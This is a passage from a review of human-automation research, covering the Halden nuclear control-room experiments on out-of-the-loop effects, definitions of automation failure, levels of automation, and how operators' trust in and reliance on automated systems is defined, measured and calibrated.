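The crew began with a routine test of the plant's pressure relief system, opening and closing 16 small pilot valves over about half an hour. One of these failed, so a relief valve stuck open. The crew was supposed to stop the flow by closing a second valve, the block valve. The experimenters then introduced a disturbance, followed by an automatic reactor shutdown. Both brought the relief system back into use and exposed the stuck valve again. A crew that did not close the block valve quickly risked a rapid fall in temperature and a loss of coolant.

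If the lumberjack effect held, crews with more automation would understand less and handle the fault worse. Jamieson and Skraaning found no reliable difference in workload or in performance on the fault. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation rather than falling as expected.

Jamieson and Skraaning's *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* describes related experiments from the same research programme, run by the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. In a French simulator in 2002, automating the procedures made routine work more efficient and had no detectable effect on awareness, workload or performance during failures. The participants were mostly engineers working alone, and they did not have to use the software, so the result is hard to apply to crews.

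In a 2009 experiment, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators helped when something failed. The researchers used performance scores, video, interviews and a button pressed by an expert observer to look for moments when crews had dropped out of the loop. They identified 17 probable cases for experts to examine. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that performance did not decline as expected.

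### The reply and the counter-reply

Wickens and colleagues welcomed a test with professionals but denied that it was fair. Their most important objection is that the experiment did not test the relevant kind of failure. The lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation whose degree varies, which in this experiment was the procedure software. That software would have failed if it had vanished from the screen, recommended a wrong step or not reported a critical change. Instead, a valve in the plant stuck while the software kept working as designed. Software that helps crews with a fault should make them better at dealing with it, and more help may improve their performance further.

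This objection is largely right, though the plant fault also affected the software. The stuck valve left the conditions for the next step of the procedure unmet, so the automation could not continue and the crews had to work out how to proceed without its help. However, the software never wrongly reported that the valve had closed, and relying on it would do the most damage in that situation.

Wickens and colleagues also rejected the measure of situation awareness. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the experimenters compared these ratings with those of experts. Operators may know a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. General experience with the plant could also produce a good score.

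Jamieson and Skraaning defend the questionnaire as a way to avoid interrupting the crews. It grew out of an earlier measure that tracked operators' eye movements, and scores on that measure correlated with a standard test that freezes the simulator, with a magnitude of about 0.5. This lends some support to the eye-tracking measure but only weak support to the later questionnaire. Their argument about consistency is better, because the meta-analysis itself accepted indirect signs of awareness, such as following wrong advice. Still, the reported rise in awareness is the least secure of their findings.

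Critics also objected to the size of the experiment. With eight crews, it could easily have missed a real decline in performance. Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion. They added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments and again found no effect on response time (p = .78) or task performance (p = .70). By their calculation, the larger data set had a 94 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size they were looking for. This makes a large effect in these scenarios unlikely, but it does not address the objection that the software never failed.

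Wickens and colleagues also pointed out that the experiment did not measure routine performance, a limitation Jamieson and Skraaning had acknowledged. The experiment could therefore test only one side of the trade-off. This is a smaller problem than it sounds, since hardly anyone disputes that automation improves routine performance.

Finally, Wickens and colleagues thought Jamieson and Skraaning had given too little weight to the operators' own opinions. The crews had rated their work with the software as harder at higher degrees of automation.

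Later critics added that all four scenarios contained a stuck valve, so crews were probably no longer surprised after the first. The reply was that many crews still found the solution late or not at all. Critics also suggested that following a procedure is less risky than continuous control, where out-of-the-loop effects tend to be stronger. If so, the lumberjack effect is a tendency that depends on the kind of work. One negative experiment cannot refute it, but designers can rely on it less than on a law that holds everywhere.

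### What counts as a failure of automation

The argument over the valve turned into an argument about definitions. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson contend that researchers have defined automation failure either too narrowly or too broadly. On the narrow definition, a function simply stops or gives wrong output because something in the automation itself has broken. The broad one covers any behaviour of the automation that people did not expect. Skraaning and Jamieson propose three categories in between:

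- elementary failures, in which a part of the automation breaks, such as its power supply or its program
- systemic failures, in which the automation works as designed but a bad sensor, a hidden flaw in its logic or a conflict with another system leads it to do the wrong thing
- breakdowns of interaction, in which people cannot tell what mode the automation is in or what it is trying to do

They place slips and misunderstandings by people and organisations under a separate heading.

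The 2009 crash of Turkish Airlines flight 1951 shows that automation can fail as a whole even when one part of it follows its program correctly. A faulty altimeter indicated that the aircraft was almost on the ground while it was still on its approach. The automatic throttle then cut the engine power, as it would in a normal landing.

Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, take the pilots' side and argue that, for an operator, any fault that removes the automation's help or makes it behave wrongly is an automation failure. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, goes further and places failures within a whole system of people and machines. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues, more practically, that human factors specialists should concentrate on how displays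 show what the automation is doing, both when it breaks and when it works as designed.

Even a defender of the lumberjack effect has accepted that the stuck valve represents many real failures. But defining automation failure widely enough to include both stuck valves and false diagnoses does not settle the original dispute. Operators can easily see that software has gone blank, but they get no such warning when it acts on a false reading. Their prior reliance on the software may matter much more in one case than in the other. A finding about stuck valves therefore cannot replace one about false diagnoses.

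Experiments have tested few of the possible kinds of automation failure. Kanaan and Donmez sorted the failures staged in studies of driving automation into the new categories and found that only two studies used a systemic failure. Researchers at Halden have begun testing how nuclear operators respond to systemic failures. Their results could do more to resolve the dispute than further argument about the old experiment.

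### When operators and measurements disagree

Jamieson and Skraaning report that the degree of automation in the nuclear experiment accounted for about 41 per cent of the variation in operators' ratings of cooperation with the software, after setting aside stable differences between individuals. It accounted for about 20 per cent of the variation in ratings of out-of-the-loop difficulty. Both kinds of rating supported the lumberjack effect, but measured performance did not.

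Jamieson and Skraaning suspect that the operators disliked unfamiliar software, already had a low opinion of automation, or picked up on what the experimenters expected. Others reply that experts can sense when they have less spare capacity. A crew may handle a fault as well as ever while knowing that it could not have coped with one more alarm, and a performance score would not show this.

That reply would be stronger if the crews had also reported a higher workload, since people who keep up their performance by trying harder should feel the effort. No such effect appeared, though a crew might lose track of what the software is doing without feeling any busier. The experiment cannot distinguish poor ratings caused by unfamiliarity from those caused by having little spare capacity. A second experiment could, by giving crews several weeks to get used to the software and then adding another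 fault at the busiest moment. Poor ratings should fade with practice if unfamiliarity caused them, whereas the extra fault should hurt performance most at the highest degree of automation if crews had little spare capacity.

Before anyone runs that experiment, a designer can use the ratings as a reason to ask the operators which steps they found hard to follow and to stage failures at those steps. The ratings alone are too ambiguous to justify rejecting a system.

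### What a designer can use

The benefit of automation in routine work is well supported, although it depends on the system. The harm after automation fails has moderate support from laboratory work, mostly with students. No study has convincingly demonstrated this harm among licensed nuclear crews, or shown that they are safe from it. The figure of −.337 therefore can't be taken as the harm from automating a control room, and the Halden results don't prove that there is none.

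Given this uncertainty, keeping people involved in choosing actions is a sensible precaution when there is time for it and they may have to take over. It makes routine work somewhat slower and less accurate. When a response is needed within seconds, that loss is too great, and the NRC's advice to automate applies.

The level of automation also matters. If the benefit comes from working out an action oneself, simply approving the software's recommendation may preserve little of it. A nurse who confirms hundreds of recommended doses at level 5 is no longer really choosing them. Levels 2 and 3, at which the software lists or narrows the options, would leave more of the choice to the nurse. The nurse could also record a choice before seeing the software's. That takes longer, and the hospital would need to check that the delay does not harm patients.

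When designers stage failures to test recovery, they should include errors by the support system at each degree of automation they are considering. For example, the procedure software might skip a step or report an open valve as closed, without the crew knowing which run contains the error. Staging only plant faults would show how well the software helps the crew, but not what happens when the software is wrong.

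### Levels describe the machine, not the joint work

Johnson, Bradshaw and their colleagues, who study teamwork between people and robots, object to the whole idea of levels of automation. A level describes how much the machine does by itself, but not what the person and machine need from each other to work together. Those needs can differ greatly between two systems at the same level.

Two drug pumps can both be at level 5 on the scale and still give a nurse different amounts of information and control. One might display a recommended dose with two buttons, "accept" and "reject". The other might show which readings led to the dose, indicate what the pump will do if the pressure keeps falling, and let the nurse change the dose. A nurse could catch a bad recommendation far more easily with the second pump. Johnson and Bradshaw say designers should ask whether each party can observe what the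 other is doing, predict what it will do next and direct it when necessary. Making a machine more independent can increase the need for all three, because people have more to keep track of when the machine does more.

They also object that a single scale mixes a machine's ability to manage without help with its permission to act. A machine may have either without the other. The dangerous case is a machine with permission to act in situations it cannot handle, and a level number alone does not reveal it.

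Levels of automation have also been hard to apply to real work. In a 1998 experiment at Halden, two process experts and a nuclear engineer classified six realistic scenarios by level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to check the classification against the simulator's records. They counted the automatic controllers, protective devices and programs in each scenario, measured how long each was active and subtracted the manual work in various ways. Different formulas gave different answers, none of which matched the experts' classification, and the researchers found they could justify almost any level for a scenario.

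Practitioners have had mixed experiences with levels of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on airlines that had written strict levels into their policies. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions in many combinations, which can't be ranked in a single order from least to most automated. Several airlines dropped the levels and let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation. At a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found levels useful, and nobody said yes. The car industry, by contrast, has adopted a standard with six levels of driving automation, though it leaves out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance.

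These failures are a stronger objection to assigning one level to a whole aircraft or plant than to assigning one to a single function. For example, "The pump may not start this drug until a nurse approves" is a level 5 rule clear enough for an engineer to build, a nurse to learn and an inspector to check. A full design would add the details Johnson and Bradshaw ask for, including what the nurse sees before approving and how the nurse can stop the pump afterwards.

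## Trust: what it is, what raises it and how it is measured

A nurse who approves a drug pump's recommended dose seldom has time to recalculate it, so approving it means taking a risk. How readily the nurse does so depends partly on trust, defined earlier as an attitude towards a system whose help is uncertain. That definition goes back to *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which adds that the person must be vulnerable to a bad result. The trusted party can be a person or a machine. If the nurse could be certain of the dose, or if a wrong dose did no harm, the nurse would not need to trust the pump.

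Researchers have defined trust as an expectation, as a willingness to take a risk on someone, or as the risky act itself. Lee and See arrange these in a sequence. For example, a nurse's beliefs about a drug pump shape her attitude to it, the attitude shapes her intention to approve a dose, and the intention leads to approval if nothing prevents it. Lee and See use the word "trust" only for the attitude. Two experiments on trust may therefore have measured different steps in the sequence.

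### Trust and its neighbours

Trustworthiness is a property of the pump. If a software update introduces an error, the pump immediately becomes less trustworthy, but the nurse's trust stays the same until a dose looks wrong.

Reliance is behaviour, and it can occur without trust. A nurse with four deteriorating patients may distrust the pump but still approve its doses because calculating them would take too long. Lee and See describe the opposite case, in which operators trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on.

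Trust is also separate from self-confidence. An experienced nurse may trust the pump and still calculate the dose by hand, expecting to do it slightly better. A trainee who distrusts the pump may use it anyway because they distrust their own arithmetic more. Lee and See cite an experiment in which operators' trust in an automatic controller was statistically independent of their self-confidence.

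Trust and acceptance tend to go together. Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Trust and Attitudes In the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence*, combined 40 studies and found that perceived usefulness influenced acceptance indirectly, through trust and attitudes. But trust does not guarantee acceptance. A nurse may trust the pump's doses completely and oppose it because it takes away a skilled part of the job, while another may welcome a pump that seems only fairly good, as a second opinion.

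### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information that people base their trust on. Performance is what the automation does, including how reliably and predictably. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the operator is using it for that. A nurse might trust a drug pump because its doses have been right for months, because it calculates them from blood pressure in a way that makes sense, or because its maker designed it for patients recovering from surgery.

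A nurse who knows the process by which the pump sets the dose can judge cases that have never come up. If the pump relies on blood pressure readings, a loose cuff could cause a wrong dose, which the nurse could not predict from the pump's past successes. Trust based only on past performance also tends to be fragile, because a few failures remove its whole basis.

Computerisation can take away information that operators use to judge a process. In the 1980s the researcher Zuboff interviewed a boiler operator who had once judged the fire by its colour and the boiler by its sound. After the move to a computerised control room, the operator felt uneasy without these cues.

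Operators can trust a machine before they have seen how it performs. When experimenters gave operators a written description of what the automation was for, they started out with a high level of faith in it. One early theory had held that faith comes only after people learn whether a machine is predictable, much as trust grows between romantic partners. Early faith makes sense for newly installed equipment, which has a manual and a reputation but has not yet been used on the ward.

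Reputation can mislead, though. People respond more slowly to an alarm that often goes off for no reason. In an experiment that Lee and See describe, gossip that understated how often this happened counteracted the effect.

### What people bring and what they learn

Two nurses can trust the same pump to different degrees, and one nurse's trust in it can change from day to day. Hoff and Bashir (2015) explain such differences by dividing trust into three layers. Pak (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, considers theirs the most detailed framework on how the field of use might affect trust.

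- Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation, which may reflect personality, age or culture.
- Situational trust depends on the circumstances, such as the difficulty of the task, the risk, and the person's workload or mood.
- Learned trust comes from what a person has heard about a system beforehand and from experience with it.

A nurse who is wary of machines in general may come to trust a particular pump after it has worked well for a year, then trust it less on a night when the patient is a small child.

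People with a trusting disposition may be better at supervising automation than suspicious people. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4 per cent of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7 per cent. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do, but say this needs more research. One surprising experiment cannot establish it, though it is a reason not to select operators for their suspicion of machines.

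### Asking people how much they trust a system

The most widely used questionnaire is the Trust in Automation Scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate twelve statements from 1 to 7. Seven are favourable, such as "The system is dependable", and five are unfavourable, such as "I am wary of the system". The score is the average of all twelve ratings, with those for unfavourable statements reversed so that a 7 becomes a 1. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the scale works for AI.

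In their first study, 270 Americans each read a short account of a self-driving car, a virtual assistant for choosing phone plans or a medical diagnosis app. The system performed well in some accounts and badly in others. Average trust in the medical app was 4.66 in the good version and 2.66 in the bad one, and the scale separated good from bad versions of the other two systems almost as clearly. The scores also predicted whether people expected to follow the system's advice. For the car, the other variables together explained 35 per cent of the variation in this intention, and adding the trust score raised the figure to 77 per cent. But the participants had only read about the systems, not used them.

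Jian and colleagues regarded trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single dimension, but McGrath and colleagues found that the scale's favourable and unfavourable statements formed two separate factors. *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk*, which reports a survey of 923 people, also treats trust and distrust in AI as two factors. A single average can therefore hide a mixed attitude. An operator who answers 4 to every statement scores 4.0, while one who answers 6 to every statement, strongly agreeing that the system is both dependable and suspect, scores 4.3. The second operator may have good reasons for both answers, which would be useful to a designer. Familiarity also raises the trust score, although a nurse can be very familiar with an unreliable pump.

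A twelve-item trust questionnaire takes too long to answer during a task, so researchers usually give it at the end. A nurse whose trust collapsed at noon and recovered by three might then report much the same trust as a nurse whose trust never changed. McGrath and colleagues developed a three-item version for repeated use, and it predicted intentions much as the full scale did.

Many experimenters ask for a single rating instead. A single rating is quick enough to collect repeatedly, as Kraus (2019) did during simulated automated drives in *The more you know*. However, experimenters cannot tell from one number which function the driver has in mind. Researchers also often write their own question, which makes results hard to compare. Asking may also change the answer by prompting people to think about a system they had stopped noticing.

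### Reading trust from behaviour and the body

Researchers can measure trust by watching what operators do instead of asking them questions. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) lists measures such as how often people follow a system's advice, delegate decisions to it or check its work. Researchers who use these measures assume that people who trust a system depend on it more and supervise it less.

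How much people rely on a system does not measure how much they trust it. Suppose that nurses approve 70 per cent of the doses a pump proposes without checking them in an ordinary week, and 90 per cent in a week when half the staff are ill. Their trust may not have changed, because they may just have less time to check. Approval rates also depend on hospital rules and on the nurses' confidence in their own arithmetic. A nurse who rejects a dose may trust the pump but have information about the patient that the pump lacks. Researchers who use reliance to measure trust also cannot find out whether trust causes reliance, because they have defined the two as the same thing.

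Eye movements are also hard to interpret as a measure of trust. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention*, a NASA study, follows up earlier observations that people may look less at automation they trust more. But a nurse may look away from an automated pump because another patient has called.

Lower skin conductance suggests less emotional arousal and mental effort, and it is associated with higher trust. But an operator may also be calm because the work is dull. Li and colleagues describe a system that continuously estimates drivers' trust from skin response, heart rate and eye movements. It can track changes that a questionnaire would miss, but its developers need another measure of trust to train and check it. If they use ratings, errors in those ratings will carry over into the system's estimates.

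Combining measures and looking at where they conflict is probably the most informative approach. If nurses rate the pump poorly but approve nearly every dose, the hospital should find out whether they approve because they don't have time to do anything else.

### What raises trust

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) pools 164 comparisons between groups or conditions from 30 studies, and 63 correlations from 16. It reports the comparisons as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average trust scores measured in standard deviations, and the correlations as *r*, which runs from −1 to +1.

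| Factors | Comparisons (*g*) | Correlations (*r*) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Related to the person | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Related to the automation | 0.53 | 0.41 |

The two kinds of factor have nearly equal effects in the comparisons, but automation-related factors matter far more in the correlations. Judging by *r* squared, automation-related factors share about 17 per cent of their variation with trust, while factors related to the person share under 3 per cent. One possible reason is that experimenters can compare groups of people who differ sharply, while a correlation usually includes many people in the middle. Much of the variation in trust remains unexplained.

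The researchers found too few studies of the environment, such as the task or the team, to calculate its effect. A later meta-analysis of trust in robots, by Hancock and colleagues (2021), did include it. Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, reports that this meta-analysis found correlations with trust of 0.60 for the robot's performance, 0.45 for its other attributes, 0.22 to 0.27 for human factors, and 0.17 to 0.27 for tasks and teams. Kalluri is inconsistent about how many studies the meta-analysis covered, so the ranking is safer to use than the exact figures. The ranking agrees with the 2016 result that the machine matters more than the person, and that the machine's performance matters most.

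*Trust in Artificial Intelligence* draws on 65 articles and finds that characteristics of the person, the AI and the context all predict trust in AI. Reliability is one predictor, and anthropomorphism, meaning human-like features such as a voice or a face, is another. *The Impact of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence Agents on Human-Agent Trust* (Zhou, Zhao and Zhao, 2025) found that such features had a stronger effect when the AI acted as a servant than when it acted as a collaborator. A manufacturer could therefore raise nurses' trust in the pump by giving it a pleasant voice, without improving its dosing. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* offers its results to designers who want to raise or lower trust.

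Explanations seem a more respectable way to raise trust, since people can learn something about the process from them. In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. They argue that developers should aim for lasting trustworthiness rather than immediate trust.

In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), participants made loan decisions with AI systems of differing quality and rated their trust from 1 to 5. Average trust rose from 2.98 with no explanation to 3.51 with a basic one, 3.87 with one that used the context and 4.22 with an interactive one. Novices responded most to the presence of an explanation, while experts' trust matched the quality of the systems more closely. A good explanation should help people recognize a bad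 system and trust it less, so a rise in average trust does not show that the explanations worked.

### How successes and failures move trust

Trust changes gradually. According to Lee and See, a fault's largest effect on trust is immediate, and further effects follow over time. Trust declined and then recovered after a temporary fault, but with a permanent fault it fell until operators understood the fault and learned to work around it.

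A fault's predictability affects trust at least as much as its size. A small fault with erratic results damaged trust more than a large, constant error. A nurse can allow for a pump that always recommends 10 per cent too much, but not for one that is sometimes 3 per cent too high and sometimes 3 per cent too low. Operators who lost trust in one automatic controller did not come to distrust others that worked independently.

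First experiences have a lasting effect on trust. In one experiment, people whose system was unreliable at first trusted it less even after it improved. Lee and See suggest that a feedback loop causes this. An operator who distrusts a system takes over by hand, has little chance to see that it has improved, and so keeps distrusting it. A small difference in initial trust may therefore lead one operator to always use the automation and another to never use it. The loop should be weaker for software that only displays information, because operators can check it without relying on it.

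Researchers have recently tried to estimate trust as it changes. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (Williams, Chapman and colleagues, 2025), 51 volunteers supervised simulated robots searching for 30 survivors. Volunteers could spread the robots out to search faster or bring them together to detect survivors more reliably, and they did subtraction problems in between. They reported changes in their trust in steps of 5 percentage points, and the simulation paused if they had reported nothing for 45 seconds.

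Leaving out special rules that keep trust between 0 and 100 per cent, the model is

T(next) = a × T(now) + b × P(now) + g

Here *T* is trust and *P* compares the robots' recent rate of finding survivors with their longer-term rate. The constant *a* sets how much current trust carries over, *b* sets the effect of performance, and *g* is a constant input. The model uses one set of constants when the robots do badly and another when they do well, so trust can fall and rise at different speeds.

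Williams and colleagues sorted the volunteers into three groups by their values of *a*. About 59 per cent reacted at similar speeds to good and bad performance. Another 33 per cent lost trust quickly and regained it slowly, and 8 per cent lost it slowly and regained it quickly. For the group that lost trust quickly, *a* was 0.988 in bad periods and 0.997 in good ones. If performance holds steady, trust moves towards a settled level, and *a* is the share of the remaining gap that is left after each step. The small difference in *a* therefore compounds, and after 60 steps about 48 per cent of the gap (0.988⁶⁰) remains in a bad period, against 84 per cent in a good one.

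Other parts of the result are less certain. For the same group, *b* was negative in both kinds of period, which would mean that slightly better performance slightly lowered trust. The model may describe how long trust lasts better than it describes what changes it. The group models for the two minorities had smaller maximum errors than models fitted to each individual, which Williams and colleagues attribute to the individual models fitting the first session too closely. But the smallest group had about four people, and the largest error among four people will usually be smaller than the largest among fifty. The clearest finding is that one model for everybody fits some people badly, so a designer who assumed that all operators forgive at the same speed would misjudge a large minority of them.

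### Calibration, and whether more trust is better

Calibration is how closely an operator's trust matches the system's trustworthiness. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They also describe resolution, which is how well differences in trust reflect differences in capability, and specificity, which is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or only to the system as a whole.

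Suppose diagnostic software in a control room correctly identifies 95 per cent of pump faults but only 55 per cent of sensor faults, and the two kinds of fault are equally common. Four operators estimate how often the software is right.

| Operator | Pump faults | Sensor faults | Match with the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 55% | Correct for both |
| B | 75% | 75% | Correct on average, wrong for each |
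| C | 99% | 95% | Slight overtrust on pumps, severe on sensors |
| D | 60% | 20% | Distrust of both, but a correct view of the difference |

B will doubt many correct diagnoses of pump faults and believe many wrong ones of sensor faults, but would appear perfectly calibrated in a survey about the software in general. Most trust questionnaires can't be used to compare trust with accuracy, because a score of 5 out of 7 doesn't correspond to any percentage accuracy. Experimenters can instead ask for estimates like those in the table, or at least check whether trust rises and falls with performance.

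Operators can trust automation too much or too little. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation malfunctioned. The crew trusted it too much and did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Lee and See also describe paper mills where operators trusted automatic controllers too little and rejected them, losing much of the controllers' benefit.

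The best argument for encouraging trust is that operators who never use a good system cannot learn that it is good. A hospital, for example, may need to persuade nurses to try one. But promising too much can backfire, because people who expect automation to be perfect may abandon it when it makes mistakes. Supervised practice that includes some failures would give nurses experience with the system without leading them to expect perfection.

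Trust and performance can diverge widely, as they did in Kalluri's simulation, where simulated people worked with simulated robots under rules that Kalluri wrote. The scenario with unreliable robots produced the highest trust score, 73.2, although only 33.4 per cent of tasks succeeded. The most productive scenario produced the lowest, 38.2. Each failure was meant to reduce trust more than a success increased it, but mechanisms for repairing trust, such as communication, kept restoring it. The simulation cannot show that real people would behave this way, but it gives designers reason to ask how a reassuring message after each error will affect operators who ought to be losing trust.

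How reliable operators believe a system to be is separate from how much they check it. In a critical organisation, overtrust can kill people while distrust mostly wastes time, which is a reason to check more but not to trust the system less than its reliability warrants. A nurse who knows that a pump is right 99 times in 100 can still check every dose of a dangerous drug. If the same nurse wrongly believed that the pump was right only half the time, they would spend effort checking harmless doses too.

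For the same reason, when an operator misses a failure, that does not prove they trusted the system too much. If the pump makes one error in 10,000 doses and each check takes three minutes, checking all 10,000 to find that error would take 500 hours. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the error could cause and what else the nurses could do with the time.

### Whether anyone can trust a machine

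Some philosophers hold that people can rely on machines but not trust them, because trust requires another party who could betray it. A nurse whose colleague falsifies a chart has reason to feel betrayed, while a nurse whose pump breaks may be angry but has not been betrayed.

Lee and See write that automation has no intentions, while loyalty, goodwill and shared values are central to trust between people. People also care how a colleague sees them. In an experiment with a simulated pasteurisation plant, an automatic controller ran a pump, but some participants believed another person was running it. Those participants delegated more readily if they thought others saw them as less trustworthy. Participants who knew the controller was a machine showed no such effect. In both groups, trust fell quickly when the controller performed badly.

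The objection is therefore a good reason to be careful about applying findings on trust between people to machines, but a weaker reason to give up the concept. Reliance is a behaviour, and researchers still need a word for the attitude that often comes before it. The hurried nurse who approves a suspect dose relies on the pump without having that attitude. Calling the attitude "confidence" would meet the philosophers' objection without changing any of the experiments.

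The choice of word matters more for the questionnaires. Jian and colleagues' scale has respondents rate whether a system is deceptive, underhanded or has integrity, which seems to imply that machines have motives. McGrath and colleagues tested it with a story about a phone-plan assistant that listed sponsored plans first without telling the customer. The motive was the company's rather than the software's. Likewise, a nurse who rates a drug pump as deceptive may be sensibly judging its manufacturer, and the hospital could not answer that suspicion with the pump's error rate alone.

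## Reliance: when operators hand work over, and how well the pair then performs

Nurses' trust in a drug pump affects the division of work only if it leads them to let the pump set doses. Whether patients benefit depends on which doses the nurses accept and which they change. Researchers have studied how trust affects reliance and how reliance affects results, mostly with simulated factories, simple detection tasks and, more recently, AI assistants.

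### Trust against self-confidence

According to an influential hypothesis, operators use a system when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in themselves, and work by hand when their self-confidence is higher. If this is right, an organisation can change how much operators use a system without changing the system itself. For example, extra practice at manual control would raise operators' self-confidence and so reduce their use of the automation.

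Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, turned the hypothesis into a mathematical model. Trust *T* and self-confidence *C* both change gradually:

T(now) = (1 − s) × T(before) + s × B(system) + random variation

C(now) = (1 − s) × C(before) + s × B(self) + random variation

Here *B* is the operator's current belief about the system's capability or their own, and *s* sets how quickly the corresponding attitude, trust or self-confidence, follows that belief. The operator's preference for automatic control is trust minus self-confidence, *T* − *C*. The operator switches to automatic control only when this difference rises above a threshold, and back to manual only when it falls below the negative of that threshold.

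Suppose trust and self-confidence both run from 0 to 1, the threshold is 0.2 and an operator's self-confidence is 0.7. An operator working by hand switches the automation on only if trust exceeds 0.9. If the automation is already on, the operator switches it off only if trust falls below 0.5. Between 0.5 and 0.9, the operator carries on as before. Two operators could therefore give identical ratings and behave in opposite ways because one started the shift by hand and the other started with the automation on.

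In the model, if operators cannot judge a controller while it is switched off, their belief about it drifts back towards their first impression. A bad first impression can therefore return even after experience has corrected it.

### The pasteurisation plant

Much of the early evidence comes from a simulated plant for pasteurising milk. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, rebuilt one version of it. Raw milk flows into a vat, and a pump sends it to a heater. Milk that leaves the heater at between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius goes to the output vat. Cooler milk returns to the start, and hotter milk burns and is wasted. The operator adjusts the steam by hand but can either set the pump by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. The score is the share of the milk that is properly pasteurised.

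In the rebuilt plant, the experimenters made the pump deliver the flow it was set to, always 10 per cent more, or an amount that varied at random. Its display was either accurate or had one of the same two kinds of error. Each operator ran all nine combinations of pump and display.

*Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reported two experiments with the original plant. Trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed, and any sign of incompetence reduced it, even one that didn't affect the plant's output. Trust correlated strongly with use, and operators did the work by hand when they distrusted the automation. They also monitored the automation less when they trusted it more.

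In *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* (Lee and Moray, 1992), John Lee and Neville Moray added disturbances to manual control. Operators switched to manual when faults made automatic control impossible, but very few switched to automatic when disturbances interfered with manual control. Most kept going by hand, even when this led to a catastrophic failure. The effort of switching does not explain this, since turning on the automation took no more keystrokes than a manual command.

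Lee and Moray concluded that operators are biased towards persisting with manual control. However, the two situations were not quite equivalent, because an automatic controller that cannot work at all leaves the operator no real choice, whereas someone struggling by hand can always hope that the next adjustment will succeed. A fairer comparison would degrade both kinds of control equally. Still, the result suggests that operators in trouble may not call for automatic help, which is a risk for organisations that count on them to do so.

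John Lee's dissertation (1992), *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, contains the main evidence for the hypothesis. Operators rated their trust and self-confidence as they ran a plant with three automatic controllers. A model that combined the two ratings with each operator's individual bias accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 per cent of the variation in how much they used the controllers. A further experiment with different faults gave similar results, and the biases matched the operators' general attitudes to automation.

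Those high percentages must partly reflect habit and temperament, as well as trust and self-confidence. They came from a time-series model, which uses earlier values to predict later ones, and people tend to go on doing what they were just doing. The model also included each operator's personal leaning towards manual or automatic control.

Jieun Lee's replication suggests that habit can be very strong. Twelve students took part, but the analysis excluded three who let the plant crash. Six of the remaining nine never switched modes, whatever faults the pump had; three controlled it only by hand and three used only the automatic mode. The group as a whole used automatic control much more than the operators in the original study. This may reflect how familiar automation had become by 2020, or it may be chance, given so few participants.

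### A system better or worse than its user

In the pasteurisation plant, it is hard to tell whether an operator should use the automation. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, used a task in which this was clear. They had 80 students inspect simulated products, half of them faulty, and pass or reject each one based on the length of vertical bars on a screen. The lengths for good and faulty products overlapped, so nobody could be right every time. Each student first worked alone, then did 200 trials with a system that displayed a green or red cue. Half the students had a system that was better than they were, and half had one that was worse. Within each half, only some were told after each decision whether they had been right.

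The researchers measured performance by sensitivity, the ability to tell faulty products from good ones:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of faulty products that someone rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good products that they reject. The function *z* converts each share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. Guessing gives a *d′* of 0, while 80 per cent hits and 20 per cent false alarms give about 1.68.

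| | Person alone | System alone | Pair without feedback | Pair with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better system | 1.79 | 2.60 | 2.00 | 2.48 |
| Worse system | 1.79 | 1.05 | 1.60 | 1.61 |

For someone who makes both kinds of error equally often, 1.79 corresponds to being right about 81 per cent of the time, 2.60 to 90 per cent and 1.05 to 70 per cent. Students with the better system could have reached 90 per cent by always following its recommendations. Without feedback they reached about 84 per cent, which was not significantly better than working alone. Students with the worse system should have ignored it, but they followed it often enough to fall to about 79 per cent.

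Feedback raised the pair with the better system to about 89 per cent, almost as good as the system alone, but did not help the pair with the worse system. Oddly, it seems to have worked without changing trust. The paper's abstract reports a rise in trust, but the analysis found no significant effect of feedback on the trust ratings. The students' confidence in their decisions did rise, and since they made those decisions with the system's help, that rating may partly reflect confidence in the system.

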